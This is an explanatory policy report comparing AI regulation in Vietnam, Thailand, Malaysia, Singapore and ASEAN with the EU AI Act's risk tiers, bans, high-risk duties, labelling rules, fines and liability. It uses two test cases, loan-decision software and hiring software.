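# AI laws in Southeast Asia and what they take from the EU AI Act

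## The EU's risk tiers and ASEAN's voluntary guide

Governments in Southeast Asia first approached artificial intelligence with voluntary ethics principles, guidelines and testing tools for companies. Since 2025 several of them have been moving to binding rules. Vietnam has a dedicated AI law in force, Thailand and Malaysia published proposals for comment in July 2026, Indonesia has drafted a presidential regulation, and the Philippine Congress has dozens of bills before it. All of these efforts came after the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the first comprehensive AI law in the world according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, which raises the question of how much each takes from that Act.

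The Act's central device is the risk tier, a class of AI systems or uses that the law groups by possible harm, each class carrying its own duties. A country can adopt that device in full, or it can adopt little more than the phrase "high-risk", and from a distance the results look alike. Six questions, put to every text in turn, help to tell them apart:

1. Does the text ban any uses of AI?
2. Who writes the list of high-risk systems, and what is on it?
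3. What duties follow, and who checks them?
4. What must companies label?
5. Does the text regulate general-purpose models, meaning models such as large language models that can serve many tasks inside many different systems?
6. What are the penalties?

Two invented products serve as test cases. One is software that decides loan applications from individuals. The other is software that screens job applicants.

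### Bans and the high-risk list

The EU's top tier, "unacceptable risk", consists of prohibited uses. Article 5, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in its online edition of the Act, has barred eight of them since 2 February 2025:

- manipulation that causes significant harm
- exploitation of people's age, disability or social situation to the same effect
- social scoring
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime
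- untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places

Several of these have exceptions. For instance, police may still use live face recognition to look for a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

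Another ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A provider (whoever puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name) breaks the ban by offering a system meant to generate such material, or one that foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards.

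High-risk systems are the tier below banned ones. The law allows them only if the provider and the deployer (whoever uses the system in professional or commercial activity) meet special duties. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. One applies if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must already pass an outside check under the EU product safety laws in Annex I. Many medical devices fall into this category.

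The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. The entries in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* list particular uses, so a system is not high-risk just because it works in one of these areas. They include software that grades exams but not software that plans a school's timetable.

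The EU's legislators wrote the list into the Act itself. The Commission, the EU's executive, may amend it, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block an amendment by objecting within three months.

Article 6(3) also exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk tier if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that this exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or performance at work.

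### Duties, labels and fines

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the obligations. It must run a risk management system, control the quality of its data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach adequate levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. After the sale it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign people to oversee the system.

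Before a high-risk system is sold, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas do this check themselves. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider may check its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (official technical standards that bring a presumption of compliance) or common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs third-party certification. AI inside Annex I products generally follows the procedure of the product law concerned. The Commission has the power to introduce outside checks in the other seven areas, but as the Act stands, a Southeast Asian law that required third-party certification of hiring software would be stricter than the EU's.

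Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-made audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to begin marking.

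A separate chapter of the Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers general-purpose models. Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models have the heaviest duties, including testing for systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission points providers to a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, providers that follow the code do not get the presumption of compliance that harmonised standards would give them, and the Commission has not yet requested standards for these models.

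Fines depend on worldwide annual turnover. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* lists three ceilings: €35 million or 7% for a prohibited use, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million for breaching its duties on high-risk systems, while a start-up with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000 for the same breach. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3%.

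### A high-risk tier that does not yet apply

The high-risk duties take up much of the Act but do not yet apply. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, enacted the delay and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules were due to apply. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

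The EU's legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities and assessment bodies that were not ready. According to the European Parliament timeline, the European standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus, despite allowing extra time, changed this only cosmetically. The amending text supports her on the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, which it leaves unchanged, but it does loosen some duties, mainly for smaller firms.

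### The loan software and the hiring software in the EU

Software that decides loan applications from individuals is high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III, which covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes scores that only support a human decision on a consumer loan or mortgage, and scores that a credit agency produces for other companies. Point 5(b) does not cover fraud detection or tools that value only the collateral or help applicants fill in the form. It also does not cover systems that score only companies, because it concerns natural persons.

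Credit scoring can look like the social scoring that Article 5 prohibits. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that scoring borrowers on relevant financial data is normally high-risk but lawful, so long as it does not lead to unjustified treatment or draw on data from unrelated social contexts. A lender that lowered people's scores for their behaviour on social media could violate the prohibition.

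The hiring software falls under point 4(a), on recruitment and selection. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that ranks CVs is high-risk even when recruiters can override it, because its ranking is a primary input to their decision. The law firm McCann FitzGerald warns employers in its *Employment Spotlight* that adding a "human in the loop" will not by itself change the classification. The Article 6(3) exit can apply to tools that only schedule interviews or only check a professional licence against an official register. A program that job seekers use to polish their own CVs is not on the list.

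Neither test case qualifies for the exemption, since both systems profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will make the final decision on borderline products, but neither case is borderline. From December 2027 the provider of either system will have to meet the full set of high-risk duties and check its own compliance. The lender or employer will have to tell applicants about the system, and applicants can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. The lender's and employer's duties differ only in that Article 27 requires a lender, but not normally a private employer, to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

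### ASEAN's guide and Singapore's frameworks

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) cannot legislate for its members as the EU can. In February 2024, its digital ministers endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which gives companies and governments non-binding advice. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness, security and accountability, and recommends how companies should organise themselves, manage their data and models, and communicate with users.

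The guide covers risk but leaves companies to assess it themselves. A lender that followed it would estimate how likely its loan software is to harm applicants and how serious the harm could be. It would then decide whether people should approve each decision, supervise and step in when necessary, or not be involved. An employer would do the same with its hiring software. The guide contains almost nothing on the six questions, with no bans, no official high-risk list, no outside checks and no penalties.

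ASEAN deliberately made its guide voluntary. Reuters, which had seen a draft, reported in October 2023 that EU officials had been touring Asian countries to win support for rules like their own, and that ASEAN was taking a more business-friendly approach. National policies were also largely voluntary at the time. Indonesia issued a circular on AI ethics in 2023 and Malaysia published voluntary guidelines in 2024, while Thailand had drafted binding rules in 2022 but not adopted them. In 2025 ASEAN expanded its guide, which is still voluntary, to cover generative AI, with recommendations on deepfakes, false output, incident reporting and ways to trace where content comes from.

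Much of this came from Singapore, whose 2019 Model AI Governance Framework supplied the guide's structure. Singapore has since added AI Verify, a toolkit companies use to test their own systems. Singapore also added a framework for generative AI in 2024 and one in January 2026 for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. It had no general AI law at the start of 2026.

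Singapore still regulates AI. It legislates on particular harms, as with its 2024 ban on deepfakes of election candidates, and otherwise relies on the laws and regulators that already cover each sector. The loan software would fall to the financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which proposed guidelines on AI risk management for financial institutions in November 2025. The hiring software would be subject to the Workplace Fairness Act, passed in January 2025, which targets discrimination in hiring generally and has no high-risk tier for software.

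### The Brussels effect

The "Brussels effect" is one explanation for why countries that had just endorsed a voluntary guide would turn to something like the EU's tiers. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term in a 2012 article of that name to describe how EU rules spread. The first way is through market access. A company that wants European customers must follow European rules, and if keeping two versions of a product costs more than keeping one, it will sell the European version everywhere. The AI Act could spread this way because it applies to companies anywhere that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. The second way is imitation, where a government that wants an AI law adapts the EU's existing definitions and lists. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial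 Intelligence* (2022), expected both to happen for at least parts of the EU's rules.

The best reply to the market-access argument is that much AI software is easy to split by country. Alex Engler made this point in a 2022 Brookings analysis of the draft Act, where he expected worldwide effects for AI in traded products and on international platforms, but little effect on systems built for local use. Both test cases are often local. A Vietnamese bank's loan software, trained on Vietnamese borrowers, may never assess a European customer, and its maker has no commercial reason to follow Annex III.

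Imitation of the EU AI Act is plausible but hard to prove. Regulators have long sorted technology by risk, and ASEAN's own guide does so without EU-style tiers, so the term "high-risk" in a new law is weak evidence of borrowing. Details with no other likely source are stronger evidence, such as a split between providers and deployers, a list of high-risk uses that follows Annex III's areas, and a conformity assessment before sale. A law with all of these would still need standards, assessors and a working regulator, and the EU did not have enough of those in place to start its own high-risk tier on time.

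## Vietnam: from the industry law of June 2025 to a list of 46 high-risk systems

Vietnam passed two laws regulating AI in six months. In June 2025 the National Assembly passed the Law on Digital Technology Industry (71/2025/QH15), which covers AI, procurement preferences, quality standards, semiconductors and digital assets, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The main AI rules, in Chapter IV, distinguished high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, from "high-impact" systems, which have many purposes and large numbers of users. The chapter also required identifying marks on some AI-made products and left most of the detail to the government.

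When the industry law took effect on 1 January 2026, the Assembly had already passed a dedicated AI law to replace its AI chapter. Article 33 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), number 134/2025/QH15, annulled Chapter IV and four related provisions elsewhere in the industry law from 1 March 2026. Some law firms missed this. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said on 30 March that the industry law's AI provisions still applied alongside the new ones. Article 33 rules this out, and Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026) correctly describes the industry law's whole general AI framework as replaced.

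### Drafts close to the EU model

The drafts of the AI law, which date from September to November 2025, were much closer to the EU AI Act than the final law was. The 10 October version, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* ("Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence", 2025), had four risk tiers and placed six kinds of system in the top tier, "unacceptable" risk. Four of them match EU bans: harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, and unlawful mass collection of face images for recognition databases. The other two were local additions and covered fake content that seriously endangers public order or national security, and AI meant to oppose the Vietnamese state.

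The rules on general-purpose models are even better evidence of borrowing. Providers would have had to document their models and give the companies building on them the information they needed to comply. Open-source models were partly exempt unless they posed "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk would also have had to do adversarial testing, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The EU Act has the same two levels of duties, a similar open-source exemption and the term "systemic risk", but the drafters left the computing threshold to the government instead of copying the EU's figure of 10^25 operations.

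The October draft went further on liability than the Act, which has no compensation rules. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have been liable without proof of fault, unless they could show they had taken all the required risk management measures. They would also have needed insurance or an equivalent financial guarantee.

The drafts differed on fines. The text of 10 October did not tie them to revenue, but a consultation draft from the same month did (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Vietnam draft AI law for consultation released*). The bill that Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung presented to the Assembly on 21 November capped ordinary fines for organisations at 2 billion dong (about $76,000). According to the news site VietNamNet, fines could reach 2% of the previous year's revenue for severe violations and 2% of global revenue for repeat offenders.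 The EU's maximum for a prohibited use is 7%.

### What changed before the vote, and who asked for it

Companies had little time to comment. Tran and colleagues urged them to hurry because the Assembly session that was to pass the law would open on 20 October. On 15 October the national business chamber, VCCI (2025), held a workshop on the draft with the ministry and the Assembly's science committee. LuatVietnam, which runs a legal database and an AI legal assistant, was one of the companies that commented that month. In *Góp ý Dự thảo Luật AI* (2025), it asked for a more flexible check before launch, so that the law would not slow down new products, and for more specific labelling rules.

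Some of the changes came from the Assembly. Anh Huy reported in *Proposal to add regulations prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate elections* that the science committee asked for a list of prohibited acts so that violations could be spotted early, from research through to use. The final law has such a list. The committee also wanted clearer accountability, particularly for foreign companies that offer AI services across borders.

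Other changes reduced those companies' obligations. MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* reported that a revised draft had no data localisation or registration requirements for foreign providers and set lighter duties for general-purpose models. MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law* reported that a draft without data localisation requirements was released after an Assembly discussion.

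The Assembly passed the law on 10 December 2025. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence*, from the state broadcaster VOV, reports that 429 of 434 deputies voted in favour. The minister said the high-risk safeguards drew on the EU and South Korea, and the measures to promote AI resembled Japan's. He said the law avoided fixed technology lists and rigid risk classifications because they would go out of date, and that the Prime Minister could update the high-risk list without going back to the Assembly. The drafters dropped a proposed independent national AI committee and gave the coordinating role to the ministry.

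The four tiers became three and the revenue-based fines were dropped, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). It is unclear who pressed for the change in fines. MLex gave no reason for it, and the minister's explanation, as VOV reported it, does not mention fines. Businesses had an obvious interest in removing them, but that does not show that they pressed for the change.

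### How the law works

The final law has high, medium and low tiers, and puts its bans in a separate article. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins thinks this makes classification clearer, since the tiers apply only to systems that are otherwise lawful. The change in what the law bans is more important. Article 7 still bans deceptive manipulation that causes serious harm, exploitation of vulnerable groups, and fake content that seriously endangers security or public order. It also bans using data unlawfully, disabling human oversight and removing mandatory labels. The specific bans on social scoring and on scraping faces are gone, although a general ban on using AI for anything already illegal could still cover some cases.

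Under Article 9, a high-risk system is one that could cause significant damage to life, health, rights, public interests or national security. A medium-risk system is one that could confuse, influence or manipulate people because they do not realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content. All other systems are low-risk.

Providers classify their own systems under Article 10. For a medium-risk or high-risk system, they must prepare a file supporting the classification and notify the ministry through an online portal before launch. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically, check medium-risk ones through reports and samples, and look at low-risk ones mainly after incidents or complaints. The rules for medium-risk systems are stricter than the EU Act, which does not require the provider of an ordinary customer-service chatbot to notify a ministry.

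The labelling rules in Article 11 are similar to the EU's. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with AI, and put machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video. Unlike the EU, Vietnam does not require such marks on text. Deployers must label deepfakes and tell the public about any AI-made content, including text, that could mislead them about real events or people. Films and other creative works may carry less intrusive labels.

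A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before use. Under Article 13, a registered or recognised outside body must do the assessment if the Prime Minister has put the system on a list for mandatory certification. For any other high-risk system, the provider can do the assessment itself or hire such a body.

The duties in Article 14 include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, logs and human oversight, all of which are also in the EU Act. Authorities and affected people can ask for explanations of how a system works, but providers do not have to reveal source code or detailed algorithms. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If certification is mandatory for the system, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

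Article 29 departs furthest from the EU's rules. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone has managed and used it correctly, the deployer must compensate the victim. For example, a hospital that follows all the instructions for a surgical robot must still pay if the robot injures a patient. Under Article 29, it can recover the money from the manufacturer only if the two have agreed to this. The deployer is exempt only if the victim caused the damage entirely and on purpose, or if it happened in an emergency or through force majeure.

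Compliance with the risk management rules was a defence in the October draft, but the final law removes it, at least for deployers, although it also makes insurance voluntary. The liability rule helps victims because they do not have to work out which company in the supply chain was at fault. But it places the initial cost on the hospital or bank using the software, which usually has less control over the design than the software's maker.

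Two other parts of the law have no counterpart in the AI Act. Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, and the Prime Minister decides which applications count. That infrastructure includes private facilities as well as state ones, so the applications need not run on government servers. Article 22 creates a National AI Development Fund, which is financed by the state and donors and may back risky projects. Start-ups and smaller companies also get help with the cost of conformity assessments. The ministry was to draft a decree on the fund during 2026, according to VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund*.

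The definitions of provider and deployer, the conformity assessment and most of the high-risk duties suggest that the EU AI Act was a source. Baker McKenzie also notes similar terminology, but finds many discrepancies and vague points. Unlike the EU Act, the law has no duties specifically for providers of general-purpose models, and it mentions these models only as something for the state to develop and support.

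### Decree 142

The law took effect on 1 March 2026 without the rules needed to apply much of it. The government began consulting on Decree 142 on 9 February and adopted it on 30 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. The decree took effect the next day.

The decree narrows the law's reach. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) lists systems that may fall outside the high-risk and medium-risk tiers, including internal tools, office software, technical editing, some back-end processing, and AI for games and art. The decree also ties high-risk status to the Prime Minister's list, as MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026) reported. A system that seems to fit the broad definition in Article 9 must therefore also be on the list to count as high-risk.

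Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high medium and low* explains that classification applies to AI systems, and to models only when they are part of a particular system. A company that builds a medical chatbot on a language model therefore has a system to classify, while a company that only licenses the model to others has nothing to classify.

Notification works by self-declaration. The provider submits its classification and the portal automatically issues an identification code, without the ministry first approving the system. If the system uses personal data, an impact assessment prepared under data protection law can replace the classification file.

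Serious incidents have tighter deadlines. Providers and deployers of any AI system must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is urgent and within five working days otherwise, with a follow-up within 15 days. These deadlines are still looser than those in the draft decree. The EU AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days, with shorter limits for the most serious incidents.

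### The 46 high-risk systems

The list itself came two months after the decree. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is dated 30 June and took effect on 15 August. Its 46 entries are very unevenly spread:

| Sector | Systems on the list | Mandatory third-party certification |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 3 | 0 |
| Ethnic affairs and religion | 7 | 4 |
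| Healthcare | 2 | 1 |
| Banking | 2 | 0 |
| Judicial proceedings | 1 | 1 |
| Transport | 31 | 0 |
| **Total** | **46** | **6** |

Twenty-five of the transport entries, more than half of the whole list, concern only aviation. They even include software that assigns boarding gates or decides how much fuel an aircraft takes on. The list does not cover employment, which is one of the eight areas in the EU's Annex III, or migration and asylum.

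Six systems need third-party certification, and five of them serve government or the courts. Four of these decide who qualifies for benefits under ethnic policies, stop or recover benefits over suspected fraud, distribute public money, or classify people by ethnicity or religion for administrative purposes. The fifth performs large-scale biometric identification in public interest civil cases. The sixth is a robot that treats patients on a doctor's orders without a health professional confirming each adjustment. Article 14 will require foreign providers of such robots to have a commercial presence or representative in Vietnam, but few other foreign companies will need one unless the Prime Minister extends the certification list. Providers can do the AI law's conformity assessment themselves for the other healthcare entry, which covers robots that take part in surgery or guide it, and for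 the entries on self-driving vehicles.

Some uses on Vietnam's high-risk list resemble or overlap with uses that the EU bans. Vietnam allows certified systems to classify people by ethnicity or religion, which the EU prohibits when the classification relies on biometric data. Vietnam also treats monitoring pupils with biometric or emotional data as high-risk, while the EU bans most emotion recognition in schools. Real-time biometric identification at transport hubs is on the list too, although the EU bans most live identification by police.

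Companies can also easily keep a system off the list, because about 32 of the 46 entries apply only if the system acts without some form of human review, approval or supervision. For example, software that closes a runway on its own because of bad weather is high-risk, but the same software is not if the competent weather authority has to approve the closure. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved. But a person who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may hardly look at them, and the list generally does not specify how thorough the review must be.

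### The loan software and the hiring software in Vietnam

Loan software has its own entry on the list, but the entry applies only if the software makes the final decision to approve or reject credit, no credit officer independently approves that decision, and the loan reaches a threshold set by the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank. A system that meets all three conditions is high-risk, and its provider may assess it in-house. An app that instantly grants loans below the threshold is not on the list.

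The EU, by contrast, treats software that scores individual borrowers as high-risk whatever the size of the loan, even if the software only supports a human decision. The Vietnamese entry is wider in one respect, because it refers to borrowers in general and so could include companies.

The hiring software is not high-risk in Vietnam, even if it rejects applicants without human involvement. It could plausibly damage people's "rights and legitimate interests" within the meaning of Article 9, but no entry on the list covers it. A program that only ranks CVs would probably be low-risk, with no duty to notify the ministry. One that interviews applicants by chat could be medium-risk if they might mistake it for a person, and its provider would then have to notify the ministry.

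Nam Anh (2025) reported in *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* that deputies asked for more clarity on AI's effects on jobs before the vote. But the Prime Minister's list does not deal with software that replaces workers, or with the separate problem of software that chooses between job applicants.

### The portal, the fines and the 2027 deadlines

As of 5 June 2026, three months after the law took effect, the portal for submitting notifications had not opened and the government had announced no formal alternative, according to Tilleke & Gibbins.

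The law also sets no amounts for fines. Article 29 provides for administrative sanctions, criminal liability and compensation, but leaves the details of administrative sanctions to the government. VOV reported that two decrees were planned for 2026, the general implementing decree and the one on the development fund, but neither was a decree on penalties.

Listed systems that were already running before 15 August 2026 have a grace period. They must comply before 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance, and before 1 March 2027 otherwise. Systems launched in the six months from 15 August also have until 1 March 2027, whatever their sector. A bank that introduced automated lending in July 2026 therefore has a deadline six months later than one that introduced it in October.

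As of December 2026, none of the 46 kinds of system has reached its deadline for full compliance, although the authorities can already suspend a system that threatens serious damage. If Vietnam keeps to its schedule, its high-risk duties will start to become binding in March 2027, nine months before the EU's duties for Annex III.

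## Thailand and Malaysia: the proposals published for comment in July 2026

Thailand and Malaysia both asked for comments on planned AI legislation in July 2026. Thailand published a full draft act, after four years of earlier drafts and principles. Malaysia published a consultation paper on a bill that officials had not yet drafted. The Thai text is closer to the EU AI Act in structure, although it leaves the high-risk list to later decrees. Malaysia's paper also proposes a high-risk tier, but defines it by the harm a system could do, and adds a general duty for everyone who develops or deploys AI.

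### Thailand's earlier drafts

Two Thai agencies separately drafted AI legislation, but neither draft became law. The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission drafted a royal decree in 2022 to regulate businesses that use AI. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) drafted an act to promote AI innovation, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *Thailand's draft AI law* dates to 2023. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025), ETDA said in May 2025 that the early drafts followed the EU's framework and needed revising to suit Thai conditions.

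ETDA then published principles for a new law that would have left each sector's regulator to list the banned and high-risk uses in its field, on the theory that the regulator knew the risks best. A central agency would have covered the rest.

Providers of high-risk systems would have had to manage risks under a recognised standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, report serious incidents and, if they were foreign, appoint a representative in Thailand. A provider that did not meet the standard would not automatically have broken the law, but it could have been liable if harm resulted. The principles called this a "duty of care" boundary. ETDA was also considering giving people the right to have AI decisions explained and to contest them.

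Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reported in *An intelligent approach to AI governance* that ETDA planned to go to the Cabinet by the end of July 2025. The draft act came a year later.

### The draft act of July 2026

ETDA consulted on the draft from 9 July to 14 August 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) identifies four categories of AI in it, and Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives more detail on each:

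- Prohibited AI manipulates people with subliminal techniques, or causes unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A national AI committee can announce further bans.
- High-risk AI covers whatever systems a royal decree designates.
- AI subject to licensing covers systems that companies must notify, register or license before deployment, again if a royal decree requires it.
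- AI subject to transparency duties includes deepfakes, chatbots and generative AI.

Unlike the 2025 principles, the draft names some banned uses, but it still names no high-risk ones. Its ban on manipulation resembles the EU's. Its ban on discrimination is close to the EU's ban on social scoring, which also targets unjustified treatment based on unrelated data. But the committee's power to add bans is much wider than anything in the EU, where a new ban requires an amendment to the Act. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, says the draft sets no criteria for using that power (BSA, 2026).

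Under Section 35, a decree can designate a system as high-risk only if the system affects national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities, and the agency that supervises the field considers the designation necessary. The list omits employment, education and credit, which are all in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Tun-atiruj (2026) notes in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* that the draft still relies heavily on sector regulators and later rules.

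Providers of high-risk AI would have to make their systems fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator could issue guidelines in 13 areas, including bias, cybersecurity and complaint handling. Deployers would have to manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks to the authorities. These duties are similar to the EU's, which include the same six-month minimum for logs.

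The draft is vaguer about who checks compliance. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) finds little guidance on how authorities would check it and no single regulator clearly in charge. The licensing category could provide a check before launch, but only for systems that a decree puts in that category.

The labelling rules are more specific. Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video must add machine-readable marks. Anyone who publishes content on certain subjects must disclose if AI made or modified it. The subjects include elections, national security, investments, and the properties of food or drugs, and the rule also covers impersonation. Online platforms must offer ways to report such content, verify it, display labels and publish a yearly summary. The EU AI Act puts its labelling duties on providers and deployers, with none specific to platforms.

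None of the four categories is for general-purpose models, so the draft has no equivalent of the EU's chapter on them. A company that offers a model that can generate images would have the marking duties, but it would not have to publish a summary of its training data or test for systemic risk.

Fines range from 1 million to 5 million baht. The maximum, roughly €130,000, is a tiny fraction of what a large bank could be fined in the EU. For a large company, the more serious threat is losing its Thai customers. The regulator can order a company to correct inadequate safeguards and, with the minister's approval, ask a court to suspend the service or order a recall. If the company does not comply, the regulator can ask the court to make internet providers block the system.

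### Where Thailand goes further than the EU

Section 62 makes those responsible jointly liable for damage caused by a breach of the act, whether or not they were negligent. They can escape liability only if the damage resulted from force majeure, the victim's own conduct or an official order they were following. BSA reads the section as applying regardless of a company's role, so a hospital could have to pay in full for a breach by its software supplier.

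The EU AI Act has no comparable liability rule. Vietnam's liability rule applies even without a breach, but it covers only high-risk systems, while Thailand's covers AI at every level of risk.

Sections 48 and 49 of the draft would also let the national AI committee set compulsory contract terms for companies that sell AI services to government agencies or to operators of critical information infrastructure, which in Thailand includes banks, hospitals and airlines. Section 50 would let the committee require some of these services to process data within Thailand to protect "data of national importance", a term the draft does not define. The EU AI Act has nothing like this, but Vietnam's rule on national AI infrastructure is similar.

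The draft act covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in Thailand, even if they have no office there. Providers of high-risk systems must appoint a local coordinator. The EU also requires foreign providers of high-risk AI to have a representative, but some Thai representatives would need full authority to act for the provider "without any limitation of liability". The draft exempts personal use, research and development before launch, and university research that an ethics committee has approved.

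### Malaysia's consultation paper

Malaysia's science ministry published its National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics in September 2024, asking companies to voluntarily adopt principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. In its paper of 10 July 2026, the National AI Office (NAIO), part of the Digital Ministry, proposed making such principles binding and gave the public three weeks to comment. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), NAIO accepted that relying on separate rules for each sector risked inconsistent standards.

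The bill would apply to AI systems that companies sell, develop or use in Malaysia, and to those used by a deployer established there, wherever the servers are. It would exempt personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security. It would put duties on deployers and "developers". The term "developers" is broader than the EU's "providers" because it includes anyone who trains, adapts, integrates or later modifies a system.

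The paper's risk tiers are based on four kinds of harm: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the constitution, and contravention of any written law. A system developed or deployed with intent to cause harm is an unacceptable risk, and the bill would ban it. A system that creates a risk of harm without such intent is high-risk, and one that presents no foreseeable material harm is low-risk. To judge the risk, the authorities would consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

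This is very different from the EU's list of prohibited uses. An employer that installed software to read its workers' emotions would break Article 5 of the EU Act even if it meant no harm, unless the software was installed for medical or safety reasons. Under Malaysia's proposal, the software would be in the top tier only if someone meant it to cause harm. Intent is also hard to prove, particularly against a company that can point to an ordinary commercial purpose.

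According to Baker McKenzie, high-risk systems would need risk assessments, documentation, internal controls, human oversight and monitoring. A new Central AI Authority would supervise assessments, investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risks. It could delegate powers to existing regulators, which would write guidelines and codes for their own sectors. The Authority would also help organisations comply and run sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision before the full rules apply to them.

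The minister in charge, Gobind Singh Deo, said in June that the bill would help curb deepfakes, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026). But neither law firm's summary of the paper includes a labelling rule, a conformity assessment or an amount for fines. General-purpose models have no tier of their own, but the authority could set requirements for a whole class of AI systems based on their technical capabilities, and it might use this power to regulate such models.

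Malaysia's proposed incident rules are unusually broad. Developers and deployers would have to report failures, weaknesses, misuse and unexpected effects that cause or could cause harm, including near misses. If a hospital's software recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse noticed in time, the hospital would have to report it even though nobody was hurt. Members of the public could also complain directly to the authority. The EU Act requires reports only of serious incidents. Under Malaysia's rules, the authority would learn about faults earlier, but it would also receive many more reports.

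### A duty of care and a list

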